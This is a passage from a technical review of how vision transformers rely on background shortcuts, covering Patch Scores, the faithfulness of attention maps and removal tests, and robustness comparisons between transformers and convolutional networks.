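The Patch Score also differs from an attention weight, which sets how much information the class token receives from a patch. The Patch Score compares the class token and the patch token after all the information has moved between tokens. The two measures can differ greatly. In DINO, attention outlines objects, but the patch with the highest Patch Score lies outside the bounding box in more than half of the images.

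A background patch can have a higher Patch Score than an object patch even when the class token attends mostly to the object. Suppose a last layer has one bird patch with content (1, 0) and one water patch with content (0, 1), and ignore value matrices and skip connections. The class token gives the bird a weight of 0.9 and the water 0.1, so it becomes (0.9, 0.1). If the water patch uses the same weights, it also becomes (0.9, 0.1), and its Patch Score is 1. If the bird patch attends equally to both patches, it becomes (0.5, 0.5), and its Patch Score is 0.78.

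Measurements on a large DINOv2 model are consistent with this. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that the normalisation step just before attention brings the similarity between the class token and the patches close to zero, and that the attention layer then raises it markedly. Attention therefore produces much of this similarity rather than using it to select patches.

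The comparison with ResNets is also uneven. Every position in a ResNet's final features contributes directly to the prediction, but a transformer with a class token doesn't use its final patch tokens, so training doesn't directly optimize them. This can't be the whole explanation, because when Shi and colleagues trained a label-supervised transformer that averaged its patch tokens, its success at locating objects in PASCAL VOC 2007 rose only from 14.1% to 15.3%.

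### Background patches as storage and background pixels as evidence

Shi and colleagues call the behaviour "lazy aggregation" and describe background patches as shortcuts that the model uses to represent the image. "Shortcut" can mean two things here. A background patch's token may store information that came from the object's pixels, or the model may use the background's own pixels as evidence, as when water makes the answer "waterbird" more likely. Only the second kind of shortcut makes a model fail when a waterbird appears on land.

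Their masking experiment helps distinguish these. They took a ViT-Base trained on ImageNet with labels, ranked the patches of each image by Patch Score, blanked out some of them in the input and ran the model again. Removing the highest-scoring patches, up to 70% of the image, did not reduce accuracy. In some cases accuracy rose slightly, for example by 1.2% with more than half of the patches removed. Removing the lowest-scoring patches cut accuracy by as much as 60%. Most of the highest-scoring patches lay in the background, while patches on the object tended to have low scores.

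If the model had needed the pixels of the high-scoring patches as evidence, blanking them out should have made its predictions worse. The result therefore supports the storage interpretation, in which a background patch's token resembles the class token because information from the object has reached it, and the prediction does not depend on what the patch originally showed. In their introduction, Shi and colleagues cite the experiment as support for the view that the model relies on background evidence, but it is evidence against that view. The result fits better with their later explanation that information about the object spreads into the background.

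The experiment removes a patch's pixels but not its token, which can still receive information from the rest of the image, so the model can still store information there. "Storage" also overstates the role of patch tokens after the last layer, because the classifier doesn't read them. Darcet and colleagues' bird test and Jiang and colleagues' interventions are better evidence that some background tokens hold information about the object and play a part in the computation.

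The experiment does not show that vision transformers ignore backgrounds, because it measured average accuracy on ImageNet, where no one had tied the background to the label as was done in Waterbirds. A model fine-tuned on Waterbirds could store information about the bird in water patches and also treat the water as evidence, and its Patch Scores would not distinguish these two uses of the patches.

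### Tests of the proposed causes

Shi and colleagues attribute lazy aggregation to image-level labels, which don't indicate which patches matter, and to global attention, which lets information about the object spread to any patch.

They first tracked a ViT-Base and a ResNet-50 during training on ImageNet with the same settings. The transformer's accuracy rose steadily, but its Point-in-Box score rose only from about 42 to 44 and stayed below the ResNet's throughout. They conclude that the model favours background patches from the start. The nearly flat curve is weak evidence for this, because it would look the same if the position of the top patch had little to do with the object early in training. The masking experiment shows that the scores separate useful from dispensable patches in the trained model, but it doesn't show when that separation arose.

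To test the effect of having many background patches, they trained a ViT-Base with patches of 28 by 28 pixels instead of 16 by 16, which reduced the proportion of background patches by about 10%. The Point-in-Box score rose from 44 to 52, while accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. But if fewer patches are background, even a randomly chosen patch is more likely to fall inside the box, which could account for much of the gain.

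The test of global attention is more convincing. The researchers trained a ViT-Small with attention inside small windows (window size 4) instead of global attention.

| Layers with window attention | ImageNet accuracy | Point-in-Box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 50.1 |
| 1, 5, 9 and 11 | 71.7% | 52.1 |
| All | 63.9% | 59.8 |

The patches are the same size in all three models, so the chance level doesn't change. The result would be expected if high background scores come from information that has reached those patches from elsewhere in the image, since a patch of sky can't hold information about a bird if none can reach it.

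### Local attention and robustness

In Shi and colleagues' experiment, restricting attention moved the highest-scoring patch towards the object. This seems to conflict with the preprint by Ghosal and colleagues, who restricted attention to nearby patches at test time, saw worst-group accuracy fall and concluded that global attention protects against shortcuts.

Both results can hold because they concern different outcomes. Point-in-Box depends on where information about the image is stored, while worst-group accuracy depends on which information decides the label. With global attention, a model could copy information about the bird into the water patches and still base its answer on the bird, which would give it a low Point-in-Box score and high worst-group accuracy. A model with window attention could have a high Point-in-Box score and low worst-group accuracy if the bird's patches resembled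 the class token most but the token's weaker similarity to the water patches still changed the answer.

Unlike Ghosal and colleagues' model, Shi and colleagues' models used windows throughout training, so they could adapt to local attention. Even so, the model with windows in every layer lost 8.4 points of ordinary accuracy. Short-range attention evidently makes recognition harder in general, which could explain part of the fall on Waterbirds even if global attention offers no special protection.

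Fine-tuning Shi and colleagues' three models on Waterbirds and comparing their worst-group accuracy would be a direct test. Swin-Base uses window attention and did well on Waterbirds, which already suggests that local attention need not make a model rely on the background if the model is trained with it.

### Selecting patches for the class token

Shi and colleagues' remedy, LaSt-ViT, changes how the model forms its summary of the image. It replaces the usual class token with one built from the final patch tokens in three steps:

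1. Treat the entries of each patch token, called channels, as a signal and smooth it by damping its high frequencies. This turns a value x into a smoothed value x̂.
2. Give each channel of each patch a stability score, x̂ / (|x̂ − x| + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score is high if the smoothed value is positive and close to the original.
3. For each channel separately, average the values of the K patches with the highest stability scores. These averages form the new class token.

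The rationale is that object features vary less from channel to channel than background features do. This is hard to assess because the order of the channels in a transformer has no inherent meaning, and a different order would give a different smoothed signal. However, a model trained with the filter could learn an order that suits the filter.

LaSt-ViT raised the Point-in-Box score from 42.7 to 55.1 with label training, from 44.5 to 69.7 with DINO and from 39.8 to 50.1 with CLIP. The DINO model then scored close to its ResNet counterpart (71.1), but the label-trained model remained 13 points below its own. The high-norm tokens also disappeared. Patch Scores outlined objects better, as their overlap with the objects on PASCAL VOC 2012 rose from 29.5% to 41.9% for a label-trained ViT-Small and from 47.7% to 55.1% for one trained with DINO.

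Comparing ways to form the summary indicates where the improvement comes from. The models are ViT-Base networks trained on captioned images. The last column gives the overlap when the model labels regions of PASCAL VOC images without training for that task.

| Summary of the image | ImageNet accuracy | Overlap with labelled regions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | 55.8% | 10.7% |
| Average of all 196 patches | 55.3% | 13.5% |
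| Largest value in each channel | 53.1% | 71.9% |
| Average of the 98 most stable patches in each channel | 56.2% | 75.9% |

Taking the largest value in each channel without the frequency filter achieves most of the gain in overlap, so choosing patches separately for each channel seems to matter more than the filter. However, the version with the filter avoids the loss of accuracy.

All twelve benchmarks that Shi and colleagues used to evaluate LaSt-ViT measure how well a model's features locate, outline or label objects. None pairs labels with misleading backgrounds, so the improvement in Point-in-Box doesn't yet show whether worst-group accuracy improves. If the original models already relied on evidence from the object, as the masking experiment suggests for ImageNet, keeping that information in the object's own patches could produce much better maps with little change in what the prediction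 depends on.

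## Whether the patches marked as important drive the prediction

An explanation is faithful if the inputs it marks as important are the ones that change the model's output. This can be tested by removing patches and seeing how the output changes, although removing part of an image cleanly is difficult. The debate over whether attention weights are faithful explanations began with language models.

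### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions on a variety of language tasks. The learned weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of word importance, and very different weights could lead to equivalent predictions. Jain and Wallace concluded that attention weights do not provide meaningful explanations.

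Jain and Wallace found the alternative weights by editing the attention of trained models. They either shuffled the weights over the words of a text or searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the experiment with alternative weights. A two-class classifier reduces a text to a single number, and the film reviews in one dataset average 179 words, so many weightings will produce the same number. Jain and Wallace also searched separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would attend in these ways.

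Wiegreffe and Pinter tested models with a single attention layer on top of a network that reads the text word by word. They first fixed all attention weights at the same value. On a news dataset, this lowered the F1 score (an accuracy measure between 0 and 1) only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned weights could not explain much there. For detecting diabetes from hospital discharge notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

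They then trained whole models to copy the original model's predictions while attending to different words. These models succeeded, although their attention weights differed less from the original's than Jain and Wallace's edited weights did. Finally, they gave the weights to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, this network scored 0.753 with the original model's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.503 with the copying model's weights. The original weights evidently held information about which words matter, and the copying model's weights had lost much of it.

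Both sides therefore found that equally accurate models can attend differently. In 2019, Serrano and Smith studied a separate question for text: how well attention predicts the effect of removing an input. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), they removed words until the model changed its decision, and found that attention weights combined with their gradients ranked the words better than the weights alone.

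### Removing part of an image

A deletion test removes patches from an image in the order a map ranks them, highest first, and records the model's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence falls quickly. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the patches in the same order.

A convolutional network can't process an image with missing pixels, because a 3 by 3 filter needs a value at all nine positions. Experimenters therefore fill the gap with black, grey, noise or a blurred copy, and the network reacts to the filler as well as to the loss of information. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this effect missingness bias. When they blacked out random patches of ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was black,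 its predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph.

In medical images, the bias can favour one diagnosis. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a case where masking unimportant regions pushed predictions towards "healthy" although the tumour remained visible. A removal test would then wrongly suggest that those regions contained evidence of disease.

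A vision transformer can process an image with missing patches without filling the gaps, because self-attention accepts any number of tokens. Jain and colleagues cut the image into patches, added the position embeddings and then dropped the tokens of the patches to be removed. The remaining tokens kept their position embeddings, and the softmax divided the attention among them. A small vision transformer often predicted the same class even when large parts of the image were missing. When the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. Blacking out pixels also affected the transformer less than the ResNet, but dropping tokens worked better.

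Dropping tokens could still cause errors of its own, since an ordinary vision transformer never trains on incomplete images. To check this, Jain and colleagues trained new models with half of the patches missing. When they removed patches, the new ResNet-50 behaved very differently from the original, but the new transformer behaved much like its original. This suggests that the original transformer already coped well with missing tokens.

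Missingness bias can make a removal test useless. Jain and colleagues produced importance maps for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer with LIME, which removes random sets of regions and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For each model, they removed the top-ranked patches according to four maps: its own, one from the same architecture trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture and a random one. The ResNet-50's predictions changed at about the same rate whichever map was used. The transformer's predictions changed fastest with its own map and changed little with the ResNet's map or the random one.

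The bias also complicates comparisons between architectures. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the models still predicted the same other objects. The ResNet-50's predictions changed more than the transformer's. However, the ResNet received black areas where the transformer received nothing, so this difference does not establish that the ResNet relies more on people as a cue for nearby objects. Ghosal and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their consistency test by pasting a bird onto a different real background.

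### How attention maps score in removal tests

*On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) found that common removal tests could not reliably distinguish published maps from random ones. These tests remove pixels cumulatively, so the lowest-ranked pixels are removed only after the rest of the image is gone. In one example, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9, whether the ranking came from a relevance map, last-layer attention or chance. Across three datasets, random maps did about as well as several published methods and better than some.

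Their alternative, called SaCo, removes one group of pixels at a time. It sorts the pixels by their score on the map and divides them into groups of equal size, usually ten. For group i, s_i is the sum of the scores and d_i is the drop in confidence when the image's average colour replaces the group's pixels. SaCo then compares every pair of groups:

F = Σ_{i<j} c_ij (s_i − s_j) / Σ_{i<j} (s_i − s_j)

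Here c_ij is +1 if the higher-scoring group i causes at least as large a drop as group j, and −1 otherwise. Suppose three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1 and cause drops of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group causes a larger drop than the other two, which adds the score differences of 3 and 5. The second causes a smaller drop than the third, which subtracts their score difference of 2. The result is (3 + 5 − 2)/10 = 0.6. A random map scores about 0 on average, and a perfectly ordered one scores 1.

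The table gives the average SaCo scores of four attention-based maps for three vision transformers on ImageNet.

| Map uses | Last layer only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Attention weights and gradients | 0.38 | 0.46 |

Attention rollout, which Ghosal and colleagues used for their Waterbirds maps, scores 0.25, so its ranking is better than chance but often wrong. Adding gradients raises the score more than adding layers does, which agrees with Serrano and Smith's result for text. The scores also depend on the number of groups. With twenty groups instead of ten, last-layer attention falls to 0.14 and the best of the four maps to 0.37. SaCo still uses a filler, but the standard version covers only a tenth of the image at a time.

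Poolpol and colleagues used their transformer for breast scans to measure how much the filler matters. They compared three fillers (black, white and each image's minimum intensity) with attention masking, which removes a patch from the model's attention calculations and so needs no filler. The table gives the area under the confidence curve in the deletion test, where lower is better. The gradient-weighted rollout and both versions of Grad-CAM produce maps for a specific class.

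| Map | Black filler | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

When patches were filled with black, the best map beat the random map by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than the random map. All three maps clearly beat it with attention masking. Plain last-layer attention scored 0.407 and ordinary rollout 0.413 in that test, so attention contained some information about which patches mattered. The classifier was right on only 57% of the 116 test cases, and the maps may rank differently for a stronger model.

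### The Token Spuriosity Index

These tests assess maps, but a removal test can also measure shortcut reliance without one. In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues removed each of an image's 196 patch tokens in turn and measured how the model's confidence in the correct class changed. If ŷ is the confidence with all tokens and ŷ_−k the confidence without token k, the influence of token k is

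Δ_k = ŷ − ŷ_−k

They then used the bounding box that annotators had drawn around the object to divide the tokens into those inside and those outside it. The average Token Spuriosity Index (A-TSI) compares the mean influence of the two groups, and the maximum index (M-TSI) compares their most influential tokens:

A-TSI = (mean of Δ_k outside the box) / (mean of Δ_k inside the box)

M-TSI = (largest Δ_k outside the box) / (largest Δ_k inside the box)

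A value above 1 means that the outside tokens have more influence by that measure. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.90 on an image with five patches:

| Patch | Position | Confidence without the patch | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird's head | Inside | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Bird's wing | Inside | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Watermark | Outside | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Sky | Outside | 0.90 | 0 |
| Water | Outside | 0.90 | 0 |

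The mean influence is 0.04 outside the box and 0.06 inside it, so the average index is 0.04/0.06 = 0.67. The maximum index is 0.12/0.10 = 1.2. The maximum index detects the watermark's influence, which averaging dilutes. Kang and colleagues recommend the maximum index for this reason, and in their ImageNet examples it identified several images with influential watermarks.

They applied both indices to three ViT-B/16 models, one trained with labels, one with DINO, and one as a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. They excluded 11,221 of the roughly 50,000 ImageNet validation images because the box covered more than 160 of the 196 tokens. All three models classified 26,317 of the remaining images correctly, and at least one model misclassified each of the other 12,458. The table gives mean values.

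| Training | M-TSI, all models correct | A-TSI, all models correct | M-TSI, other images | A-TSI, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.49 |

On images that all three models classified correctly, DINO's most influential token outside the object had on average about a third of the influence of its most influential token inside the object. For the other two models, the average was about two thirds. All three models have the same architecture, so self-attention alone does not determine how much of the evidence comes from the object.

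Kang and colleagues conclude that models generally rely less on features outside the box when they classify an image correctly. The maximum index supports this overall, but the average index does not for the label-trained and MAE models. For the label-trained model, even the maximum index was higher on correctly classified images when the object covered more than 80 tokens.

They also calculated the indices from attention maps instead of removal effects. Across correctly classified images, the two versions of the average index had a correlation of 0.81 for DINO, 0.33 for MAE and 0.23 for the label-trained model. Attention outside the box is therefore a fairly good sign that patches there matter in DINO, but a weak one in the label-trained model. This is evidence against using attention maps to judge what Ghosal and colleagues' label-trained transformers rely on, although rollout might work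 better than the maps used here.

The correlation was below 0.1 for all three models when Grad-CAM was used instead of attention. In the breast scan study, by contrast, Grad-CAM was among the best maps. The two studies may have adapted Grad-CAM to transformers differently.

### Bounding boxes and redundant cues

The index treats everything inside the box as core features and everything outside it as a possible shortcut, which is only roughly true for many ImageNet images. Among the correctly classified images, "space bar" had the highest mean maximum index for the label-trained model (4.99), followed by "puck" (3.84) and "ping-pong ball" (3.35). The box around a space bar leaves out the rest of the keyboard, even though the keyboard is a reasonable clue. A ping-pong ball may fill only one patch, so the model has to recognise the scene from the players and other surroundings. For "rapeseed",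 some boxes enclose a few plants and others the whole field.

A box also contains background, especially around a long, diagonal object. Kang and colleagues repeated the analysis with exact outlines for 12,419 images. In most cases the indices changed by less than 0.05, so loose boxes are a smaller problem than boxes that leave out useful context.

Object size also makes the index harder to interpret. For the label-trained model, the mean maximum index on correctly classified images was 0.88 when the box covered at most 40 tokens and 0.51 when it covered 121 to 160. Kang and colleagues infer that the index detects shortcuts better for small objects, but part of the pattern could be statistical. With a 20-token box, the index divides the largest of 176 outside values by the largest of 20 inside values, and if the values are noisy, the larger group will tend to have the higher maximum.

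Removing one token at a time also misses redundant cues. Suppose a model gives "waterbird" a confidence of 0.90 if it detects water in at least one of two patches, and 0.50 if it detects none. Removing either water patch alone changes nothing, so both get an influence of zero, although removing them together would lower the confidence by 0.40. If removing a patch of bird lowers the confidence by 0.01, both indices are 0, which would normally suggest that the model relies entirely on the object.

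This weakness matters most for the shortcut in Waterbirds. Water and forest repeat over many patches, while a beak may fill only one or two, so the test is likely to underestimate reliance on the background. The test is better suited to small, unique cues such as watermarks. Kang and colleagues relate their measure to the Shapley value, which averages a token's effect over all combinations of the other tokens. The case where only that token is missing gets 1/196 of the weight in this average. In the water example, the Shapley value would give each patch half of the 0.40.

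Single tokens had small effects. Removing the most influential token lowered the label-trained model's confidence by 0.06 on average, and removing the top 20 together lowered it by 0.20. The index is therefore often a ratio of two small numbers.

As a further check, Kang and colleagues added noise either to the whole object or to everything else in 4,375 images, and took the ratio of the two drops in confidence. Noise over the whole background affects all copies of a redundant cue at once. This ratio and the average index fell on the same side of 1 in 79.5% of images for DINO, 65.8% for MAE and 59.5% for the label-trained model. Much of this agreement could be due to chance. If each measure independently put 80% of the images below 1, the two would agree on 68% of them.

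### Attention heads that respond to a shortcut

Researchers can also remove parts of the model instead of parts of the image. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined all 144 heads of a ViT-Base on 200 chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection. Clinical software had stamped text, such as hospital labels, on many of the images. The model had been trained on ImageNet pictures but had not yet learned to diagnose X-rays.

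On the first X-ray they examined, one head in the eighth layer gave 34.6% of the class token's attention to a single corner patch containing text. No other head gave more than 12.4% to any one patch. They flagged an X-ray if this head's average attention to the nine top-left patches was more than twice its average attention to the 36 central ones, and 123 of the 200 images met this criterion. In the flagged images, the nine corner patches together received about 15% of the head's attention on average (9 × 0.0164), so the first X-ray was an unusually strong example.

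To test whether the head responds to the text, they painted over the corner with texture copied from its surroundings. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the flagged images and hardly changed in the others (0.99). They also found heads that favour the corner in DeiT-Base and ViT-Large. The original head behaved the same way on a second X-ray collection.

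They then switched off the head in two classifiers fine-tuned on chest X-rays. This changed 5.0% of the predictions in one classifier and 0.5% in the other. In both classifiers, predictions for flagged images did not change significantly more often than predictions for other images. Switching off two more heads in the first classifier roughly doubled the number of changes, but still affected flagged images no more than the others (9.8% against 11.7%).

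Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many components carry the text signal, so the model can do without any small group of them. The results are equally consistent with the classifiers not using the text. The original model attended to the corner before it had learned any connection between text and disease, probably because text has high contrast. The two additional heads qualified because their attention was concentrated, and the study doesn't show that they respond to text. The painting experiment measured attention, not the diagnosis. Testing whether the fine-tuned classifiers change their diagnosis when the text is painted over would help decide between the two explanations.

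The same ambiguity affects their finding that fine-tuning does not remove the behaviour. After they trained all layers on 200 images, 121 of the 123 flagged images still met the criterion. They argue that the text remained useful for predicting the label, but a head that the prediction doesn't use would also stay the same, because it would get almost no training signal.

In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) wrote CLIP's image representation as a sum of contributions from individual heads and patches. Unlike an attention map, this approach measures what a head adds to the output. Because CLIP places images and text in the same space, they could describe a head's contribution in words. They found that many heads specialised in a property such as location or shape, and used this knowledge to remove spurious features from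 the representation.

### Cues that spread through the network

Even after the patches that originally showed a cue have been neutralised inside the network, other tokens may still carry its effect. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied when this happens. They ran each image through a classifier twice, once unchanged and once with the cue removed or replaced. In Waterbirds the cue was the background. At a chosen layer l of the first run, they replaced the values at the cue's positions with those from the second run and let the network finish. Their measure of how much this undoes the cue's effect is

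W_l = (z − z_l) / (z − z_0)

where z is the predicted class's score for the original image, z_l is the score after the replacement and z_0 is the score for the image without the cue. A value of 1 means that the replacement undoes the whole effect, and 0 means that it undoes none of it.

The two-layer transformer used earlier to explain rollout shows how W can fall when a patch is replaced after the first layer instead of at the input. Suppose the attention weights stay fixed and the class score equals the amount of water content in the final class token, which is 0.29. Of this, 0.12 travels through the class token after the first layer, 0.09 through the bird's token and 0.08 through the water's own token. Replacing the water patch at the input removes all 0.29, so W is 1. Replacing the water's token after the first layer removes only 0.08, so W drops to 0.28.

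Wang and Lu also measured locality, the share of the difference between the two runs that lies at the cue's positions. In most images, locality declined first, and W later dropped and stayed low, which they call "lock-in". UrbanCars, the second dataset in the table, contains two shortcuts, the background and an accompanying object. The last column gives the median depth of lock-in as a fraction of the network.

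| Dataset | Model | Locality declines first | Stable lock-in | Depth of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars | ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 |

Some lock-in is unavoidable in a transformer that classifies from the class token, because changing the patch tokens after the last layer can't affect the answer. But here it occurs well before the last layer, at a depth of 0.57, which would be about the seventh layer of a 12-layer ViT-B/16. From there on, changing the tokens at the background's positions can no longer alter most of the background's effect on the prediction. The model may therefore still rely on the water even when a late attention map falls on the bird.

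The claim in the paper's subtitle that classifiers keep using cues "after they are removed" refers to removal inside the network. Tests that drop a token before the first layer remain valid, since the model never receives that patch's content. Tests that block or replace tokens only in later layers can seriously underestimate a cue's influence. The X-ray head is deeper in the network than the point where lock-in typically occurs, so information about the text could already have reached the class token by other routes. That makes Muhumuza and Kalenzi's explanation more plausible, but it doesn't show that their classifiers used the text.

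Wang and Lu also trained a module that replaces the background's values at a layer chosen for each image, usually before lock-in. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 75.8% to 93.8%, averaged over the two architectures. Editing the background out of the input reached only 85.7% and lowered accuracy on images where the background fits the label. They take this as evidence that removing a cue at the input differs from resetting its accumulated influence, but a cue that never enters the network has no influence to accumulate. Input editing may have done worse because the edited images looked unusual to the classifier, which would be another case of missingness bias.

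Lock-in came slightly earlier in the transformer than in the ResNet-50 on both datasets, by 0.04 of the network's depth. Lock-in is not automatic in a ResNet-50, because the final average directly includes the background's positions. It was still frequent, which suggests that convolution also carries much of the background's influence into other parts of the image before the network classifies it.

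## Transformers and convolutional networks compared on shortcuts

When a transformer relies on shortcuts less than a convolutional network does, the difference can be attributed to self-attention only if nothing else could explain it. Some other differences between the two kinds of model affect robustness as much as the choice of architecture does.

### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

- Pre-training data. Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, tested ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong. It scored 8.6% after pre-training on ImageNet-1k and 21.7% after pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21k.
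- Training length and augmentation. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, trained the small transformer DeiT-S for 100 epochs with reduced augmentation and for 300 epochs with its full recipe. Its ImageNet-A accuracy was 12.2% and 19.2%.
- Compute. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, point out that ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 both have just over 300 million parameters, but that ViT-L/16 needs about four times as much computation per image. Its patches are half as wide, so it has four times as many. Matching parameter counts does not match the models.
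- Design choices other than attention. Transformers normally use a smooth activation function called GELU, while ResNets use ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. Bai and colleagues trained both kinds of model to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes chosen to cause errors. Under one strong attack, ResNet-50 scored 32.3% with ReLU and 40.3% with GELU, the same as DeiT-S.

Training both models with the same recipe removes one difference between them, but it can handicap the model it suits less. When Bai and colleagues switched ResNet-50 to AdamW, the optimiser that transformers normally use, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.4%. In adversarial training, the usual ResNet recipe lowered DeiT-S's ordinary accuracy by 6.6 points.

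Pinto and colleagues object that the 100-epoch schedule also hurt the performance of DeiT-S. They compare models each trained with its own best recipe, which is the comparison someone choosing a model needs. But if one model does better, the reason may be its recipe rather than its architecture.

A compromise is to adapt the training settings by rule of thumb. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) did this on Waterbirds when testing a method that trains classifiers on images with exchanged backgrounds. For the switch from ResNet-50 to a vision transformer, it changed the optimiser, cut the learning rate a hundredfold and raised weight decay tenfold, without further tuning. The transformer's average accuracy was slightly higher than the ResNet's, and its worst-group accuracy was slightly lower. Because the settings were untuned, these small differences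 don't show that either architecture is better.

### Early claims for transformers

Naseer and colleagues' best-known evidence for transformers came from blacking out parts of images. With half of the patches black, DeiT-S still classified 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 0.1% for ResNet-50.

The test favoured the transformer in two ways. First, black areas cause more missingness bias in a ResNet, and here they also lined up exactly with the transformer's patches. Second, DeiT's training recipe includes augmentations that cover or replace parts of images. Bai and colleagues showed that such augmentations can make a large difference in a related test, in which an attacker pastes textured patches onto the image. DeiT-S scored 47.7% and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 19.7%, but a ResNet-50 trained with CutMix, which pastes in rectangles from other images, scored 49.1%.

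Naseer and colleagues also found that DeiT-S relied more on shape than ResNet-50 did. In their experiments, training data also had a strong effect. They trained DeiT-S on stylised photographs, which keep an object's shape but replace its texture. The overlap between its attention maps and the objects rose from 29.2% to 37.5%, without any change to the architecture.

Paul and Chen compared ViT with BiT on six robustness benchmarks and credited both attention and large-scale pre-training for ViT's better results. One benchmark, ImageNet-9, measures reliance on backgrounds by placing objects on backgrounds from other images of the same class ("mixed-same") or from images of a random class ("mixed-rand"). The background gap is the accuracy on mixed-same minus the accuracy on mixed-rand, so a smaller gap means less reliance.

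Paul and Chen write that ViT is more robust to background changes than BiT, but in their table, changing the background lowered accuracy by 6.8 points for ViT-L/16 and 4.6 points for BiT-R101x3. ViT was still the better classifier overall, with higher accuracy on random backgrounds (81.7% against 76.6%).

In *A Comprehensive Study of Vision Transformers on Dense Prediction Tasks* (2022), Jeeveswaran, Kathiresan and colleagues extended the comparison to detecting and outlining objects. They reported that transformers were more robust and less dependent on texture. They trained every model with AdamW and the same initial learning rate. The transformers were already better on ordinary images, where the smallest transformer scored 38.2 on object detection and ResNet-18 scored 26.0, so some of their advantage on altered images would be expected.

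Bai and colleagues ran the most careful early comparison. They used DeiT-S and ResNet-50, which are similar in size and reached nearly equal ImageNet accuracy after 100 epochs of training. They then searched for the ResNet training recipe that gave the best robustness. ImageNet-C contains images corrupted by effects such as noise or blur and is scored by error, so lower is better.

| Test | ResNet-50, standard recipe | ResNet-50, best recipe | DeiT-S |
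|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 3.2% | 6.3% | 12.2% |
| ImageNet-C, error score | 57.9 | 52.3 | 48.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet, accuracy | 8.3% | 10.8% | 13.0% |

They concluded that the training setup has only subtle effects and that the key is the transformer's "self-attention-like" architecture. But the better training recipe narrowed the gap by about a third on ImageNet-A and by more than half on the other two tests.

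A direct test of the architecture used a hybrid model that fed the output of a ResNet-18's convolutional layers into a small transformer. The hybrid beat ResNet-50 by 1.1 points on ImageNet-A and 2.5 points on Stylized-ImageNet. But the transformer blocks added feed-forward networks and different normalisation as well as self-attention, so the experiment doesn't show which of these helped.

### Transformer design choices without attention

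Two of the same researchers later took part in a study that reached a different conclusion. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, added three features inspired by transformers to ResNets, but no attention:

1. The first layer cuts the image into separate patches of 16 by 16 pixels.
2. The filters in later layers are much larger, usually 11 by 11 instead of 3 by 3.
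3. Each block has one normalisation layer and one activation layer instead of three of each.

All models used the same 300-epoch DeiT training recipe and needed similar amounts of computation. The table shows one of the four modified ResNet designs. This design uses depth-wise convolution, in which each filter processes a single channel, to limit the computation that large filters require. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of objects.

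| Model | ImageNet | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.8% | 16.2% | 42.8 | 41.9% |
| Depth-wise ResNet | 79.7% | 10.6% | 50.1 | 41.3% |
| With patches | 78.5% | 17.0% | 44.3 | 44.8% |
| With all three changes | 79.4% | 18.6% | 42.3 | 45.9% |

With all three changes, each of the four modified convolutional networks beat the transformer on every robustness test in the table. So a network doesn't need self-attention to achieve the robustness that Bai and colleagues attributed to it. Attention could still contribute to DeiT's robustness, since different designs can reach similar scores for different reasons.

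Patches alone produced most of the gain on Stylized-ImageNet, possibly more because they shrink the image early than because they are separate. When Wang and colleagues shrank the image with a stack of small overlapping filters instead, the same network scored 16.2%, almost as much as with patches. On ImageNet-C, though, the overlapping filters helped much less than patches (48.4 against 44.3).

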